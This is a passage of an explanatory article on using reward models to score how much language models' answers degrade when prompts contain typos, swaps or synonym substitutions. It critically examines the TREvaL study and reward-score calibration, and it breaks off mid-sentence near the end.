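# Using reward models to judge how well language models withstand altered prompts

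## Scoring answers that have no single correct form

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. People type prompts quickly and make mistakes, and a typo or a swapped word can make the reply worse. Researchers can easily measure this effect when the reply is a letter on a multiple-choice test, but three paragraphs of explanation are harder to score because nobody has written down what they should say. One way to score them is with a reward model, a second model trained on human preferences. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people would tend to prefer. Developers built reward models to train chatbots, and researchers later used them to measure sensitivity to typos.

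In *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023) asked Beaver-7B, an openly available chat model, "what is the meaning of veronica in english?" Beaver replied that Veronica is a female given name of Latin origin meaning "true image", and added two sentences on how people use it. A reward model scored this answer 42.3. They then garbled the question slightly, to "what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh?" Most people could still guess what the user wanted, but Beaver replied that Vejonica is a small village in Serbia with around 200 inhabitants. The score fell about 28%, to 30.6. Whether that figure can be trusted depends on the reward model that produced the scores.

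Typos also lower scores on tests that have an answer key, so there is little doubt that they do harm. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 18 open models text with realistic keyboard errors. With one typo for every ten words, the Qwen models' scores on one multiple-choice test dropped from just over 50 points to around 45, but their scores barely changed on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On maths problems, their scores fell from around 40 to around 27 at the heaviest setting of seven typos for every ten words. Japanese models show much the same weakness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026), accuracy averaged 0.609 on clean prompts and was lower under every kind of typing error but one.

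### Where the answer key runs out

The figures for Qwen and the Japanese models were all calculated by comparing replies with an answer key. The simplest such measure is exact-match accuracy, the share of replies that match the listed answer. This works for multiple choice because there are only a few possible replies and one of them is right. It more or less works for short factual questions, such as the date of Christmas.

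Exact-match accuracy doesn't work for explanations. "Veronica is a female given name of Latin origin" and "it's a girl's name, from Latin" are both fine answers, but a program that looks for an exact match would accept at most one of them. Accuracy also doesn't measure how much an altered prompt disturbs a model. As Wang and colleagues point out, a typo may disturb a model without changing its choice from C to B, and then the score stays the same. The disturbance can show in a long answer from the same model.

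### Who or what does the judging

The judge is whatever assigns the quality score, and the evaluated model is the one whose answers it scores.

People are the obvious judges, and automatic judges are mostly built to imitate them. But human judgments are expensive to collect at scale. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, nine altered versions of each and seven models, which makes about 70,000 answers. People also disagree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the company hired about 40 contractors to compare answers. Those who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time, so an automatic judge that matched individual human verdicts 95% of the time on similar data would be suspicious.

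Overlap metrics compare the answer with a reference answer that somebody has already written. The best known is BLEU, which comes from machine translation:

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ)

Here pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the answer that also occur in the reference, for n from 1 to 4, and wₙ is the weight given to each length. BP is a penalty for answers shorter than the reference. BLEU takes little compute, and it agrees with people more often than its simple formula suggests. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers that real users had compared. BLEU picked the users' favourite 74.2% of the time, against 65.1% for a rule that always picks the longer answer. A large reward model reached 77.6% according to the paper's results section, or 75.6% according to its introduction. But BLEU needed five reference answers per prompt to reach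 74.2%, and other language models had to write them. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU fell to 60.9%, below the length rule. BLEU therefore works well on open questions only when good answers to them are already available.

A prompted LLM judge (often called LLM-as-a-judge) is a general language model that is prompted, without further training, to rate or compare answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints a widely used set of instructions for such a judge. The model must weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, explain its view briefly, and then name the better answer or declare a tie. It must also ignore the answers' length and order, which suggests that such judges tend to be swayed by both.

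Reward models need neither a reference answer nor instructions. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that they do the same job as evaluation metrics, because both take in generated text and output a score meant to track human preference. Metrics tend to measure one narrow aspect of quality so that people can monitor a system, while a reward model has to cover nearly everything a chatbot might be asked, because its scores steer the chatbot's training. That breadth makes it attractive for judging open questions. It also means that one number has to stand for accuracy, tone, completeness and much else, and Gehrmann notes that no single objective number can represent the value of a generated text.

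### How a reward model is built

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which is quicker than comparing two at a time because a ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 6 pairs from four answers and 36 from nine. The InstructGPT reward model learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists language models as a second source of preferences, after people. A reward model trained on their judgments imitates a model that is itself imitating human judgment.

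Next comes a change to an ordinary language model. Such a model processes text into a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and a final layer turns that state into a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The developers remove this final layer and attach one with a single output. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the new layer takes the hidden state at the very last position, after the model has processed the whole prompt and the whole answer. Written out, with x for the prompt, y for the answer and h for that hidden state:

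R(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where w is a list of weights that the model learns. The recipe has not changed much since 2022. OpenAI used a model with 6 billion parameters, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) starts from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and again adds a small layer that converts the state at the end of the response into one number. Note that h depends on x as well as y. The same answer can get a different score if the wording of the prompt changes.

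Training then adjusts the whole model so that, for each preference pair, the better answer scores higher than the worse one. The usual loss function rests on the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Nobody tells the model what a score of 42.3 should mean. It sees only which answer won. (There is an alternative for data in which people have given each answer a mark: train the model to predict the mark itself, by minimising the squared error.)

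Some reward models write about an answer before they score it. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, distinguishes scalar reward models, which return only a number, from generative ones, which write a critique, and hybrids, which do both. Without a qualifier, "reward model" usually means the scalar kind. Generative reward models overlap with prompted LLM judges, and Lambert treats the two as one topic. Where they differ, it is because developers have trained the reward model specially for judging. A written critique lets you see why an answer lost. According to *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), however, generative verdicts vary more from one run to the next, while scalar scores are opaque and prone to bias from surface features of the text.

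A cost model is built the same way as a reward model but scores harm, so lower is better. Wang and colleagues used a cost model to score harmlessness and a reward model to score helpfulness. On the Veronica question, the cost of Beaver's answer rose 62%, from 20.2 to 32.7, when Beaver started talking about a Serbian village of 200 people, although that answer seems harmless. Perhaps the cost model responds to irrelevance as well as to danger. Such models are named for what their developers wanted them to measure, but their scores may reflect something else.

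### What counts as a perturbation

A perturbation is a change to a prompt that is meant to preserve its meaning. A language model answers the clean prompt x with y and the perturbed prompt x′ with y′. Zhao and colleagues use four kinds of typo, illustrated on the sentence "Colorless green ideas smell furiously": a replaced letter ("ideaa"), an inserted letter ("greenm"), a deleted letter ("Coorless") and two adjacent letters swapped ("furioulsy"). Other researchers swap whole words, substitute synonyms or paraphrase the entire prompt.

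The words "meant to" matter in that definition because a perturbation can change or destroy the question, in which case a different answer is not the model's fault. Zhao and colleagues keep their typos out of numbers, because changing a number in a maths problem makes it a different problem. Wang and colleagues were less careful. Their heaviest misspelling turns the Veronica question into "wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc komf veruonicla ipn english?", which few users would type. One of their synonym substitutions replaces the word "of" with a colon.

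Robustness is how little the quality of a model's answers falls when its prompts are perturbed. The model's answer to a perturbed prompt, y′, can be worded quite differently from its answer to the original, y, without lowering robustness, as long as it is as good. A model that answers every question equally badly with and without typos is perfectly robust to typos by this definition.

### Is the model unstable, or the judge?

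To measure robustness with a reward model, researchers compare R(x, y), its score for the original prompt and answer, with R(x′, y′), its score for the altered prompt and new answer. The score can change because the new answer is better or worse, or because the reward model scores equally good answers differently when the prompt changes. Researchers use "robustness" for both the evaluated model's consistency and the reward model's, which can cause confusion.

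Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, showed that an unreliable marking method can make a model look much more fragile than it is. They reworded the instructions of standard tests in twelve ways, without adding typos. On the multiple-choice test ARC-Challenge, the usual automatic marking looks at the probability a model assigns to each option. Under this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the rewordings, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a prompted LLM judge was instead given the correct answers and asked whether Gemma-2's replies matched them, the standard deviation fell to 0.005, which indicates that nearly all of the apparent fragility had come from the marking.

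Some fragility remains, though. Hua and colleagues also had people mark answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all twelve wordings. The verdict was the same every time for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on a test of very hard science questions. They take this as a sign of stability, and the average scores do stay steady. But the verdict changed with the wording on the other 27% of questions, and unless the annotators made mistakes, those changes came from the models.

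Unlike their LLM judge, a reward model isn't given the correct answer, and the Veronica case shows what can happen as a result. One of the synonym substitutions produced the prompt "what is the meaning that veronica in english?" Beaver replied, correctly, that Veronica is a female given name of Latin origin meaning "true image", also used as a surname. This matched the original answer except for one minor missing sentence, on Veronica as a short form of "Veronica Angela". Yet the reward dropped from 42.3 to 31.9, about 25%, almost as much as it did for the Serbian village. The cause might be the shorter answer or the ungrammatical prompt, which the reward model also processes, but the two scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

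Testing the judge by itself can show whether a change in score comes from the judge or from the model being evaluated. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) defines a robust reward model as one that gives similar scores to inputs with the same meaning. In practice it mostly checks something weaker, whether the reward model still ranks the better of two answers first, because even a harmless change such as wrapping an answer in quotation marks could justify a slightly lower score for style. Robustness to altered prompts can be tested by rewording the prompt and scoring the same answer again. If the prompt's meaning is preserved, any change in the score comes from the judge. A reward model can fail this test because it computes its score from the prompt and the answer together, while BLEU passes automatically because its formula does not include the prompt.

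## The TREvaL procedure, from altered prompt to reward drop

The Veronica question comes from a larger experiment by Wang and colleagues, who call their method TREvaL, a loose abbreviation of "Reward Model for Reasonable Robustness Evaluation". They garble a set of questions, have a language model answer both the clean and the garbled versions, and calculate how far the average reward falls. Earlier researchers had mostly measured robustness as lost accuracy on classification tests such as GLUE, a set of language tasks that predates today's chatbots.

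The paper first appeared in September 2023 and evaluated seven models that were all new at the time. Its figures are therefore dated, and newer models may do much better.

### Choosing the questions

The questions come from Natural Questions, a dataset of real queries that people typed into Google. Wang and colleagues needed questions that call for a proper explanation, and they did not use the dataset's reference answers.

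Wang and colleagues call a question "closed" if it offers a few options to choose from, "open-ended" if it has a short factual answer, and "open" if it has no unique answer. These terms are confusing because most people would use "open-ended" for questions with no unique answer. TREvaL is meant to use only those questions.

TREvaL selects open-ended questions by having Beaver-7B answer a pool of 5,600 and keeping the 1,000 that get the longest answers. This is meant to filter out questions with one-word answers, which tend to get short replies. But chatbots often answer even these at length, so some get through. One of the paper's examples is a riddle, "i was a great islamic scholar and mathematician who died in 1131 ce", whose only right answer is Omar Khayyam. The filter also makes the choice of questions depend on Beaver, one of the seven models being evaluated.

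### Three ways to garble a question

Each question then goes through three kinds of perturbation. Misspelling inserts, deletes or replaces letters. Swapping makes two words change places, and synonym substitution replaces a word with one that should mean the same. Each kind comes in three levels, which affect 10%, 20% and 33% of the sentence, so every clean question has nine altered versions. These are the nine for "what is the meaning of veronica in english?":

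| Level | Misspelling | Swapping | Synonym substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (10%) | what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh? | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2 (20%) | what ss the mdaniiw of ueronica inu edgyish? | what is in meaning of veronica the english? | what is the meaning that veronica in english? |
| 3 (33%) | wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc komf veruonicla ipn english? | veronica the is meaning of what in english? | what is the meaning : veronica in english? |

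Two of the nine are identical to the clean question. The question has eight words, and 10% of eight is less than one, so the program probably rounded down to zero. If so, level 1 of swapping and synonym substitution left every question with fewer than ten words unchanged, and many search queries are that short. A drop rate near zero at this level is therefore weak evidence that a model withstands altered prompts.

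The program apparently applies the percentages to characters when it misspells and to words when it swaps or substitutes. The clean question has 43 characters, including spaces, and the misspelled versions contain 3, 8 and 14 replaced or added characters, which is 7%, 19% and 33%. The same level can therefore do very different amounts of damage. At level 3, misspelling has put stray letters into six of the eight words, while synonym substitution has replaced one word.

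It also makes the misspellings very heavy by the standards of later work. Zhao and colleagues used at most seven typos for every ten words. The Veronica question exceeds that rate at level 2, with eight wrong characters in eight words, and level 3 has more than twice their maximum rate.

The other two kinds of alteration, swaps and synonyms, are less exact than their names suggest. Wang and colleagues describe swapping as an exchange of words that are close together, but "what" and "veronica" are five places apart in the clean question. According to the notes for the published code, *TREvaL*, the program builds on BERT-Attack, an earlier tool for misleading text models, and uses BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find synonyms. BERT predicts which words are likely at a given place in a sentence, and a likely word can have a different meaning from the original. That would explain how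 "of" became "that" at level 2 and a colon at level 3.

### Does the question survive?

Wang and colleagues write that these perturbations leave the meaning intact from a human point of view. They don't report checking this with people, and their own examples give some reason to doubt it.

Most people could read the level 1 misspelling. Level 2 is harder because "mdaniiw" doesn't look much like "meaning", and "edgyish" could pass for a real word. The level 3 version happens to contain only added letters, so the original letters remain in order and a patient reader could work it out. But in a normal conversation, the sensible response to such a message is to ask what the user meant. Llama2-chat-7B began its reply to another heavily misspelled question by asking for the correct spelling, and that reply received less than half the reward of its original answer.

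Some of the swaps and substitutions produce a new question. "Veronica the is meaning of what in english?" reads more like a question about the word "what", and Beaver answered that "what" is a pronoun. In one version of the riddle about the Islamic scholar, the year 1131 became 115, which rules out Omar Khayyam and any other Islamic scholar because Islam did not exist yet.

Part of the reward that models lose at level 3 has nothing to do with robustness, because the evaluated model is answering a different question or an unreadable one. No one has estimated how large this part is. Lighter perturbations, closer to what people really type, would have been more useful, though Wang and colleagues list the lack of even heavier ones as a limitation of their study.

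### Scoring the answers

Each evaluated model answers all the questions, clean and altered. The Beaver-7B reward model and the matching cost model then score the answers. Wang and colleagues chose these two because they considered them the most comprehensive available. Their developers made both from Alpaca-7B and released them in the same project as the Beaver chat model. Alpaca-7B and the Beaver chat model are also among the evaluated models, so these connections could bias the results.

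Both judges process each answer together with the question that prompted it, typos included. Wang and colleagues then rescale all scores to lie between 0 and 100 and take the average for each kind and level of perturbation. The drop rate is

drop rate = (mean clean reward − mean perturbed reward) / mean clean reward

Beaver-7B, for example, averaged 43.2 on the clean questions and 39.0 with level 1 misspellings. Its score fell by 4.2 points, which is a drop rate of 4.2 / 43.2, or 9.72%. A negative drop rate means the scores went up. The model's overall figure is its average drop rate over all nine combinations of kind and level, and a lower figure means the model is more robust.

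Wang and colleagues treat only the drop rate as a sign of robustness. They argue that reward models learn from rankings, so a high average score shows that a language model writes good answers but not that it withstands typos. That seems right, although dividing by the clean average is a problem when the scale has no natural zero.

The seven models did not all receive their questions in the same form. For Llama-7B, Alpaca and Beaver, Wang and colleagues wrapped each question in a short template that announces a conversation and labels the user and the assistant. The Llama 2 models responded badly to the template and sometimes wrote the user's next message as well, so they got the bare question. This difference can affect scores a lot. When Llama2-chat-7B was asked what it means to cross the "rainbow bridge" (a place where pets are said to go when they die), its answer scored 73 without the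 template and 52.3 with it. No typos were added to the question, yet the score was 28% lower, about the same drop as when Beaver took Veronica for a Serbian village. This is only one question, but it makes comparisons between the Llama 2 models and the other three rather unreliable.

### Results for the seven models

The models belong to two families. In the first, Llama-7B is a pretrained model, which has only learned to continue text. Alpaca-7B is Llama-7B after supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. Beaver-7B is Alpaca-7B after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write answers that a reward model scores highly. In the second family, Llama2-7B is pretrained, and the three chat models have gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

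The table gives drop rates in per cent. The columns for the three kinds of perturbation are averages over the three levels.

| Model | Mean clean reward | Misspelling | Swapping | Synonym substitution | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 22.6 | 19.8 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 7.81 |
| Alpaca-7B | 37.2 | 15.4 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 7.80 |
| Beaver-7B | 43.2 | 22.1 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 10.98 |
| Llama2-7B | 50.2 | 10.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 4.89 |
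| Llama2-chat-7B | 60.8 | 12.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.41 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 62.5 | 16.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 6.26 |
| Llama2-chat-70B | 63.6 | 12.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 5.02 |

Every model lost reward overall, and misspelling caused most of the loss. For each model, the drop from misspelling was at least about three times the drop from swapping, and for Llama2-chat-70B it was over thirteen times as large. At the heaviest level, misspelling reduced Beaver's reward by 34% and Llama-7B's by 31%.

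Comparing the two at the same level is unfair, because misspelling alters far more of the question than swapping does. A better comparison is level 1 misspelling against level 3 swapping, since each affects four of the eight words in the Veronica question. Misspelling still lowers the reward more for five of the seven models, but the gap is much smaller, and for Llama2-chat-7B it nearly vanishes (3.45% against 3.30%). Beaver and Alpaca lose more from the swaps. Word for word, misspelling is probably more harmful, but by much less than the averages suggest.

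Wang and colleagues plotted the distribution of Llama2-chat-7B's rewards and found that it shifts further towards low values with each level of misspelling, while high-scoring answers become rarer. For this model, at least, the averages don't seem to come from a few disastrous answers among many good ones.

Bigger models were not clearly more robust. Among the Llama 2 chat models, the drop rate rises from 5.41% at 7 billion parameters to 6.26% at 13 billion, then falls to 5.02% at 70 billion. This could easily be chance. The tables have no margins of error, but they contain a few negative drop rates, the largest being −0.40% for Llama2-7B with level 1 synonyms. Random substitutions shouldn't improve answers, so individual entries are probably uncertain by at least a few tenths of a point. Each overall figure averages nine entries, which reduces the uncertainty a little, but all nine share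 the same clean mean, so averaging doesn't remove any error in that mean. The difference between 4.89% for Llama2-7B and 5.02% for Llama2-chat-70B is too small to justify ranking the first above the second.

### The cost results

The cost model scores harm, so a positive drop rate here means the cost went up and the answers got worse. These results are much less regular.

| Model | Mean clean cost | Mean cost with level 3 misspelling | Overall rise in cost (%) |
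|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 33.3 | 29.0 | −0.90 |
| Alpaca-7B | 27.2 | 32.7 | 7.52 |
| Beaver-7B | 25.3 | 29.5 | 7.55 |
| Llama2-7B | 35.1 | 40.5 | 6.20 |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 29.1 | 29.5 | 0.34 |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 27.9 | 29.7 | 1.00 |
| Llama2-chat-70B | 27.4 | 30.3 | 1.01 |

Judging by its cost scores, Llama-7B became less harmful as the misspellings got heavier. Its reward fell from 22.6 to 15.7 over the same range, so it was probably producing more nonsense, which is mostly harmless. But the heaviest synonym substitution raised the cost of its answers by almost 10%, and it isn't clear why a stray colon would make the model more harmful than getting a third of the letters wrong.

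Training also affected the two families differently. Supervised fine-tuning raised the overall increase in cost from about −1% in Llama-7B to 7.5% in Alpaca, and it stayed there after RLHF. In the Llama 2 family, cost rose in the pretrained model but hardly rose in the chat models.

The most likely explanation is that the experiment doesn't measure harm very well. Few people who ask what a name means are trying to get something dangerous out of a chatbot, and adding a typo to the question doesn't change that. Wang and colleagues largely concede this, writing that their perturbations were aimed at helpfulness and that testing harmlessness properly would take prompts designed to provoke toxic answers.

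### Does fine-tuning make models more fragile?

Wang and colleagues most stress their finding that fine-tuning makes models less robust. They call it surprising, and suspect that RLHF disrupts the model's parameters. The evidence for the finding is mixed, but it would be important if true, since nearly every chatbot goes through some training of this kind.

Supervised fine-tuning made no difference in the only case where the experiment isolates it, with Llama-7B at 7.81% and Alpaca at 7.80%. For Llama 2 there was no model with supervised fine-tuning alone, so the two stages can't be told apart. There the overall drop rate went up from 4.89% for the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model to 5.41% for its chat version. Wang and colleagues describe this as consistent deterioration, but the figures for each level look different:

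| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 2.85% | 5.71% | 6.11% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 1.81% | 5.59% | 8.83% |

The chat model was more robust than the pretrained model at level 1 and about equal at level 2. Its worse overall figure comes entirely from misspelling at level 3, where its drop was 20.72% against the pretrained model's 11.16%. It lost slightly less than the pretrained model from swaps and synonyms at that level. The claim about Llama 2 therefore depends on heavily misspelled prompts such as "wuhitatf isop the cmemaningc".

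The four Llama 2 models scored between 50.2 and 63.6 on clean questions, but between 44.6 and 49.9 with level 3 misspellings. Alpaca and Beaver started six points apart and finished at 27.7 and 28.4. If a question is so garbled that no model can understand much of it, all the answers will be about equally poor, and a large drop rate will mainly reflect how good a model's answers to the clean question were.

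Wang and colleagues' best evidence that RLHF makes models less robust is the comparison between Alpaca and Beaver, the model made from it with RLHF. Beaver had the higher drop rate in all nine combinations of kind and level of alteration, including the mild ones that leave the questions readable. With level 1 misspellings, its drop rate was 9.7%, against 6.7% for Alpaca. This looks like a real effect of RLHF, or at least an effect on the scores. But the evidence comes from a single pair of models, and the reward model used as the judge is closely related to Beaver. Beaver may have learned habits that this judge rewards, then lost some of them when the questions contained typos. Studies that use other measures don't all find that fine-tuning reduces robustness.

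Fine-tuning raised the scores a great deal and typos took away only some of the gain, so even if the claim is right, it doesn't mean that people who type badly should prefer a pretrained model. Beaver scored higher than Alpaca and Llama-7B under every perturbation, despite its larger drop rate. Its average with the heaviest misspellings (28.4) was higher than Llama-7B's average on clean questions (22.6). Llama2-chat-7B also beat Llama2-7B in all nine comparisons.

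### The loss-landscape argument

Wang and colleagues also support the claim with evidence that doesn't involve reward scores. They plot loss landscapes, which show how sensitive a model is to changes in its parameters.

Training adjusts the billions of numbers in a language model to make the loss, a measure of the model's errors, as small as possible. To draw a loss landscape, researchers change these numbers by many different amounts in some direction and compute the loss after each change. Plotting the results gives a surface with the trained model at or near the bottom of a valley. Small changes hardly affect a model in a flat valley but quickly make it worse in a steep one. Many researchers suspect that models in flat valleys also cope better with unfamiliar inputs.

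Wang and colleagues drew these landscapes for Llama-7B, Alpaca and Beaver, using nudges of equal strength, and concluded that the models become more fragile with each stage of training. That conclusion requires Llama-7B to have the flattest valley and Beaver the steepest. But they write that Llama-7B has "considerably lower flatness" than Alpaca, and Alpaca lower flatness than Beaver, which would make Beaver the most robust. This is most likely a wording error, because the caption under the plots repeats that robustness declines with fine-tuning. Still, it is worth checking the plots before quoting the argument.

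The argument fails even with the slip corrected. According to Wang and colleagues, the landscapes of Llama-7B and Alpaca differ clearly, yet the two models' drop rates are the same to within a hundredth of a percentage point. So the two methods don't confirm each other in the one comparison where they could have. Nudging the parameters is also quite different from misspelling a word. Both disturb the model's calculations, and it's plausible that a model sensitive to one is sensitive to the other, but three landscapes from a single family can't establish that, so they add very little to the evidence from the reward scores.

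### Later versions and later studies

The paper's claims became more modest over two further versions. In the first abstract, from September 2023, Wang and colleagues described TREvaL as an "accurate method" for evaluating robustness. They changed this to an "innovative method" for a NeurIPS workshop on socially responsible language models later that year. In the journal version, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2025, they claim only that TREvaL identifies a lack of robustness in current models. This claim is easier to defend, because showing that typos lower the scores takes much less evidence than showing that the size of the drop is correct.

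The journal abstract also puts more weight on long answers, which it says reveal how well a model has understood a question. It repeats the claim about fine-tuning and adds a call for more attention to robustness during alignment. It mentions neither a newer reward model nor a check against human judges. The 2023 version had no human ratings, although Wang and colleagues acknowledged in it that any reward model departs somewhat from what people want. They hoped that larger reward models would do better.

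Larger and better reward models have since appeared, but a brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that repeat the procedure with one of them. Recent work tends to test either the evaluated models or the reward models. Zhao and colleagues tested newer evaluated models with more realistic typos, but scored them against answer keys. Wu and colleagues perturbed the reward models' own inputs, as did *Reward Auditor* (2025), which tests whether reward models remain suitable as judges under realistic noise. Combining the two approaches would take little new software, because the *TREvaL* code lets a user choose the evaluated model and the kind and strength of perturbation. The main jobs would be to add a current reward model and tone down the misspellings.

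## What a reward score means and which prompt the judge should read

TREvaL would have a problem even with a newer reward model and lighter misspellings, because it compares the scores of answers to two different prompts, the original and the garbled one. Most reward models learn only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so nothing in their training makes those two scores comparable. Researchers can mostly avoid this problem by changing which prompt the judge reads, but this has drawbacks too.

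### What preference pairs teach a reward model

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number, here the difference between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 give σ(1.5), or about 0.82, so people should pick the first answer roughly four times out of five. Each further point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

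Training looks for scores that make people's recorded choices probable. For a pair in which people preferred answer y⁺ to answer y⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

If the winner scores 2.0 and the loser 0.5, the loss is 0.20. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the winner's score up relative to the loser's.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 also give a probability of about 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If a reward model adds any amount c(x) to every score for prompt x, the amount cancels:

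[R(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [R(x, y₂) + c(x)] = R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂)

The amount added can also differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could add 10 to every answer about Veronica and subtract 3 from every answer about the rainbow bridge, and it would fit the human choices just as well. Lambert makes this point for a single constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) extends it to any amount that depends only on the prompt, and calls this a well-known issue with this family of models. Training fixes the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, but not the scores themselves.

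This is harmless for training chatbots, because a chatbot only has to choose among possible answers to the prompt it is given. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions that differ only by c(x) lead to the same best chatbot under the usual RLHF objective. So developers have had little reason to care about the level of the scores.

The prompt-dependent constant c(x) does matter to anyone who combines several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that taking the lowest or median score is meaningless if each model has its own c(x). To address this, the paper adds a small penalty to the loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls them towards opposite sides of zero.

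That remedy wouldn't help TREvaL and could make things worse. After such training, a score means roughly how much better an answer is than the usual answer to the same prompt. If the training data included garbled prompts, the usual answers to them would score about zero on average, however poor they were, and so would the usual answers to clean prompts. The scores could then fail to show a real fall in quality.

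The Beaver reward models show how little the level of a score means by itself. The documentation for each of the three versions gives a score for the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the assistant offers to help. PKU-Alignment lists −11.4 for the first version (in *Beaver's Reward Model*), 1.8 for the second and 10.75 for the third. Because the exchange is the same, the difference of about 22 points between the first and third scores comes from the reward models.

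A shift that is the same for every prompt cancels out when researchers subtract one score from another, but a shift that depends on the prompt can distort the difference. In practice these shifts probably don't vary wildly, because a reward model uses the same weights for every prompt and tends to treat similar prompts similarly. Still, a network may process "what ismthe meaning of vejonica in engligh?" quite differently from the clean question, even though the two look similar to a person. The loss doesn't penalize a difference between their shifts.

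### Judges trained on ratings

The level of a score does matter for regression reward models, which learn to predict people's ratings. If people rated two answers 3 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 and the model predicted both ratings correctly, adding 10 to each prediction would leave their difference at 2 but raise each squared error from 0 to 100.

This anchoring makes a regression model look like the better judge for TREvaL, and it doesn't seem to reduce quality. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares the two kinds of training on HelpSteer2, a dataset with both human ratings and human preferences for the same samples. The regression models did much better, although earlier work had found the two methods about equal for models with around 70 billion parameters.

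The preference version of that dataset also leaves out pairs that the annotators couldn't tell apart, because a choice between two answers can't record a tie. This is awkward for training a robustness judge, because a perfectly robust model answers the garbled prompt as well as the clean one, which is always a tie. A judge trained on this data has to learn what a tie looks like from cases where people disagreed.

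Human ratings give reward scores a fixed meaning only to the extent that raters use the scale consistently. A rater may give a 4 to a decent reply to a hopeless question and a 3 to a better reply to an easy one, because people adjust their expectations to what was possible. And if the raters saw few misspelled prompts, the reward model has to extrapolate how they would have marked the answers.

The documentation for NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, a model that combines both kinds of training, warns that a higher score means a better answer only when the answers respond to the same prompt. Using this model in TREvaL as it stands would go against NVIDIA's advice.

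Developers could also make scores comparable by asking people to compare answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that the theory doesn't limit comparisons to a single prompt. It also shows that comparisons across prompts should give more reliable labels if scores follow a bell curve for each prompt, because the answers tend to be further apart in quality. When the training data includes such pairs, c(x₁) and c(x₂) no longer cancel, so the loss constrains the difference between them.

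For judging robustness, the ideal training pair would be a clean question with its answer and a garbled version of the same question with its answer. It isn't obvious what to ask the annotators. "Which user got better help?" would probably work, but annotators might well disagree when the model answers by politely asking the user to rephrase.

### Scores and ranks

Even when two prompts have the same level, a one-point gap can mean different things. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 100 answers to each of 10 randomly chosen prompts. They scored the answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, then plotted the scores against their ranks within each prompt.

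If the scores tracked the ranks perfectly, the points for every prompt would lie on a straight diagonal line. For most prompts they were far from it, by a distance that varied with the prompt. The same rise in score may move an answer past half of the other answers on one prompt but past only a few on another.

Balashankar and colleagues call this miscalibration, but that term makes it sound more like a fault than it is. If 100 answers to an easy question are nearly all equally good, a good judge will give them nearly equal scores, and the points will leave the diagonal. The result also comes from only ten prompts and one reward model. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a five-point drop means the same amount of damage on every question.

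They fix this by replacing the score with a rank. An answer's calibrated reward is the share of reference answers to the same prompt that score lower than it does, with ties counting as half. This share lies between 0 and 1 and stays the same if the judge adds 10 to every score for the prompt or doubles them all.

Ranking a model's answers to a garbled prompt among its other answers to the same garbled prompt would ruin a robustness test, because the scores would average about 0.5 however bad the answers were. Answers to the clean and garbled prompts need to be ranked against the same set of reference answers, written in response to the clean prompt. The judge also needs to read the clean prompt whenever it scores an answer.

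Calibrating rewards this way would also take a lot of computation. Using 100 reference answers for each of TREvaL's 1,000 questions would mean generating 100,000 extra answers, more than the roughly 70,000 in the whole original experiment. By the error bound in *InfAlign*, the calibrated reward for a single question would then be within about 0.14 of its true value 95% of the time. That is imprecise for one question but good enough for an average over a thousand. A much smaller reference set would probably be enough for the average.

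### Splitting the change in two

Researchers can separate the damage to the answer from the judge's reaction to the prompt without any new answers. They only need to score the answer to the garbled prompt a second time, next to the clean prompt. The change in score then splits into two parts:

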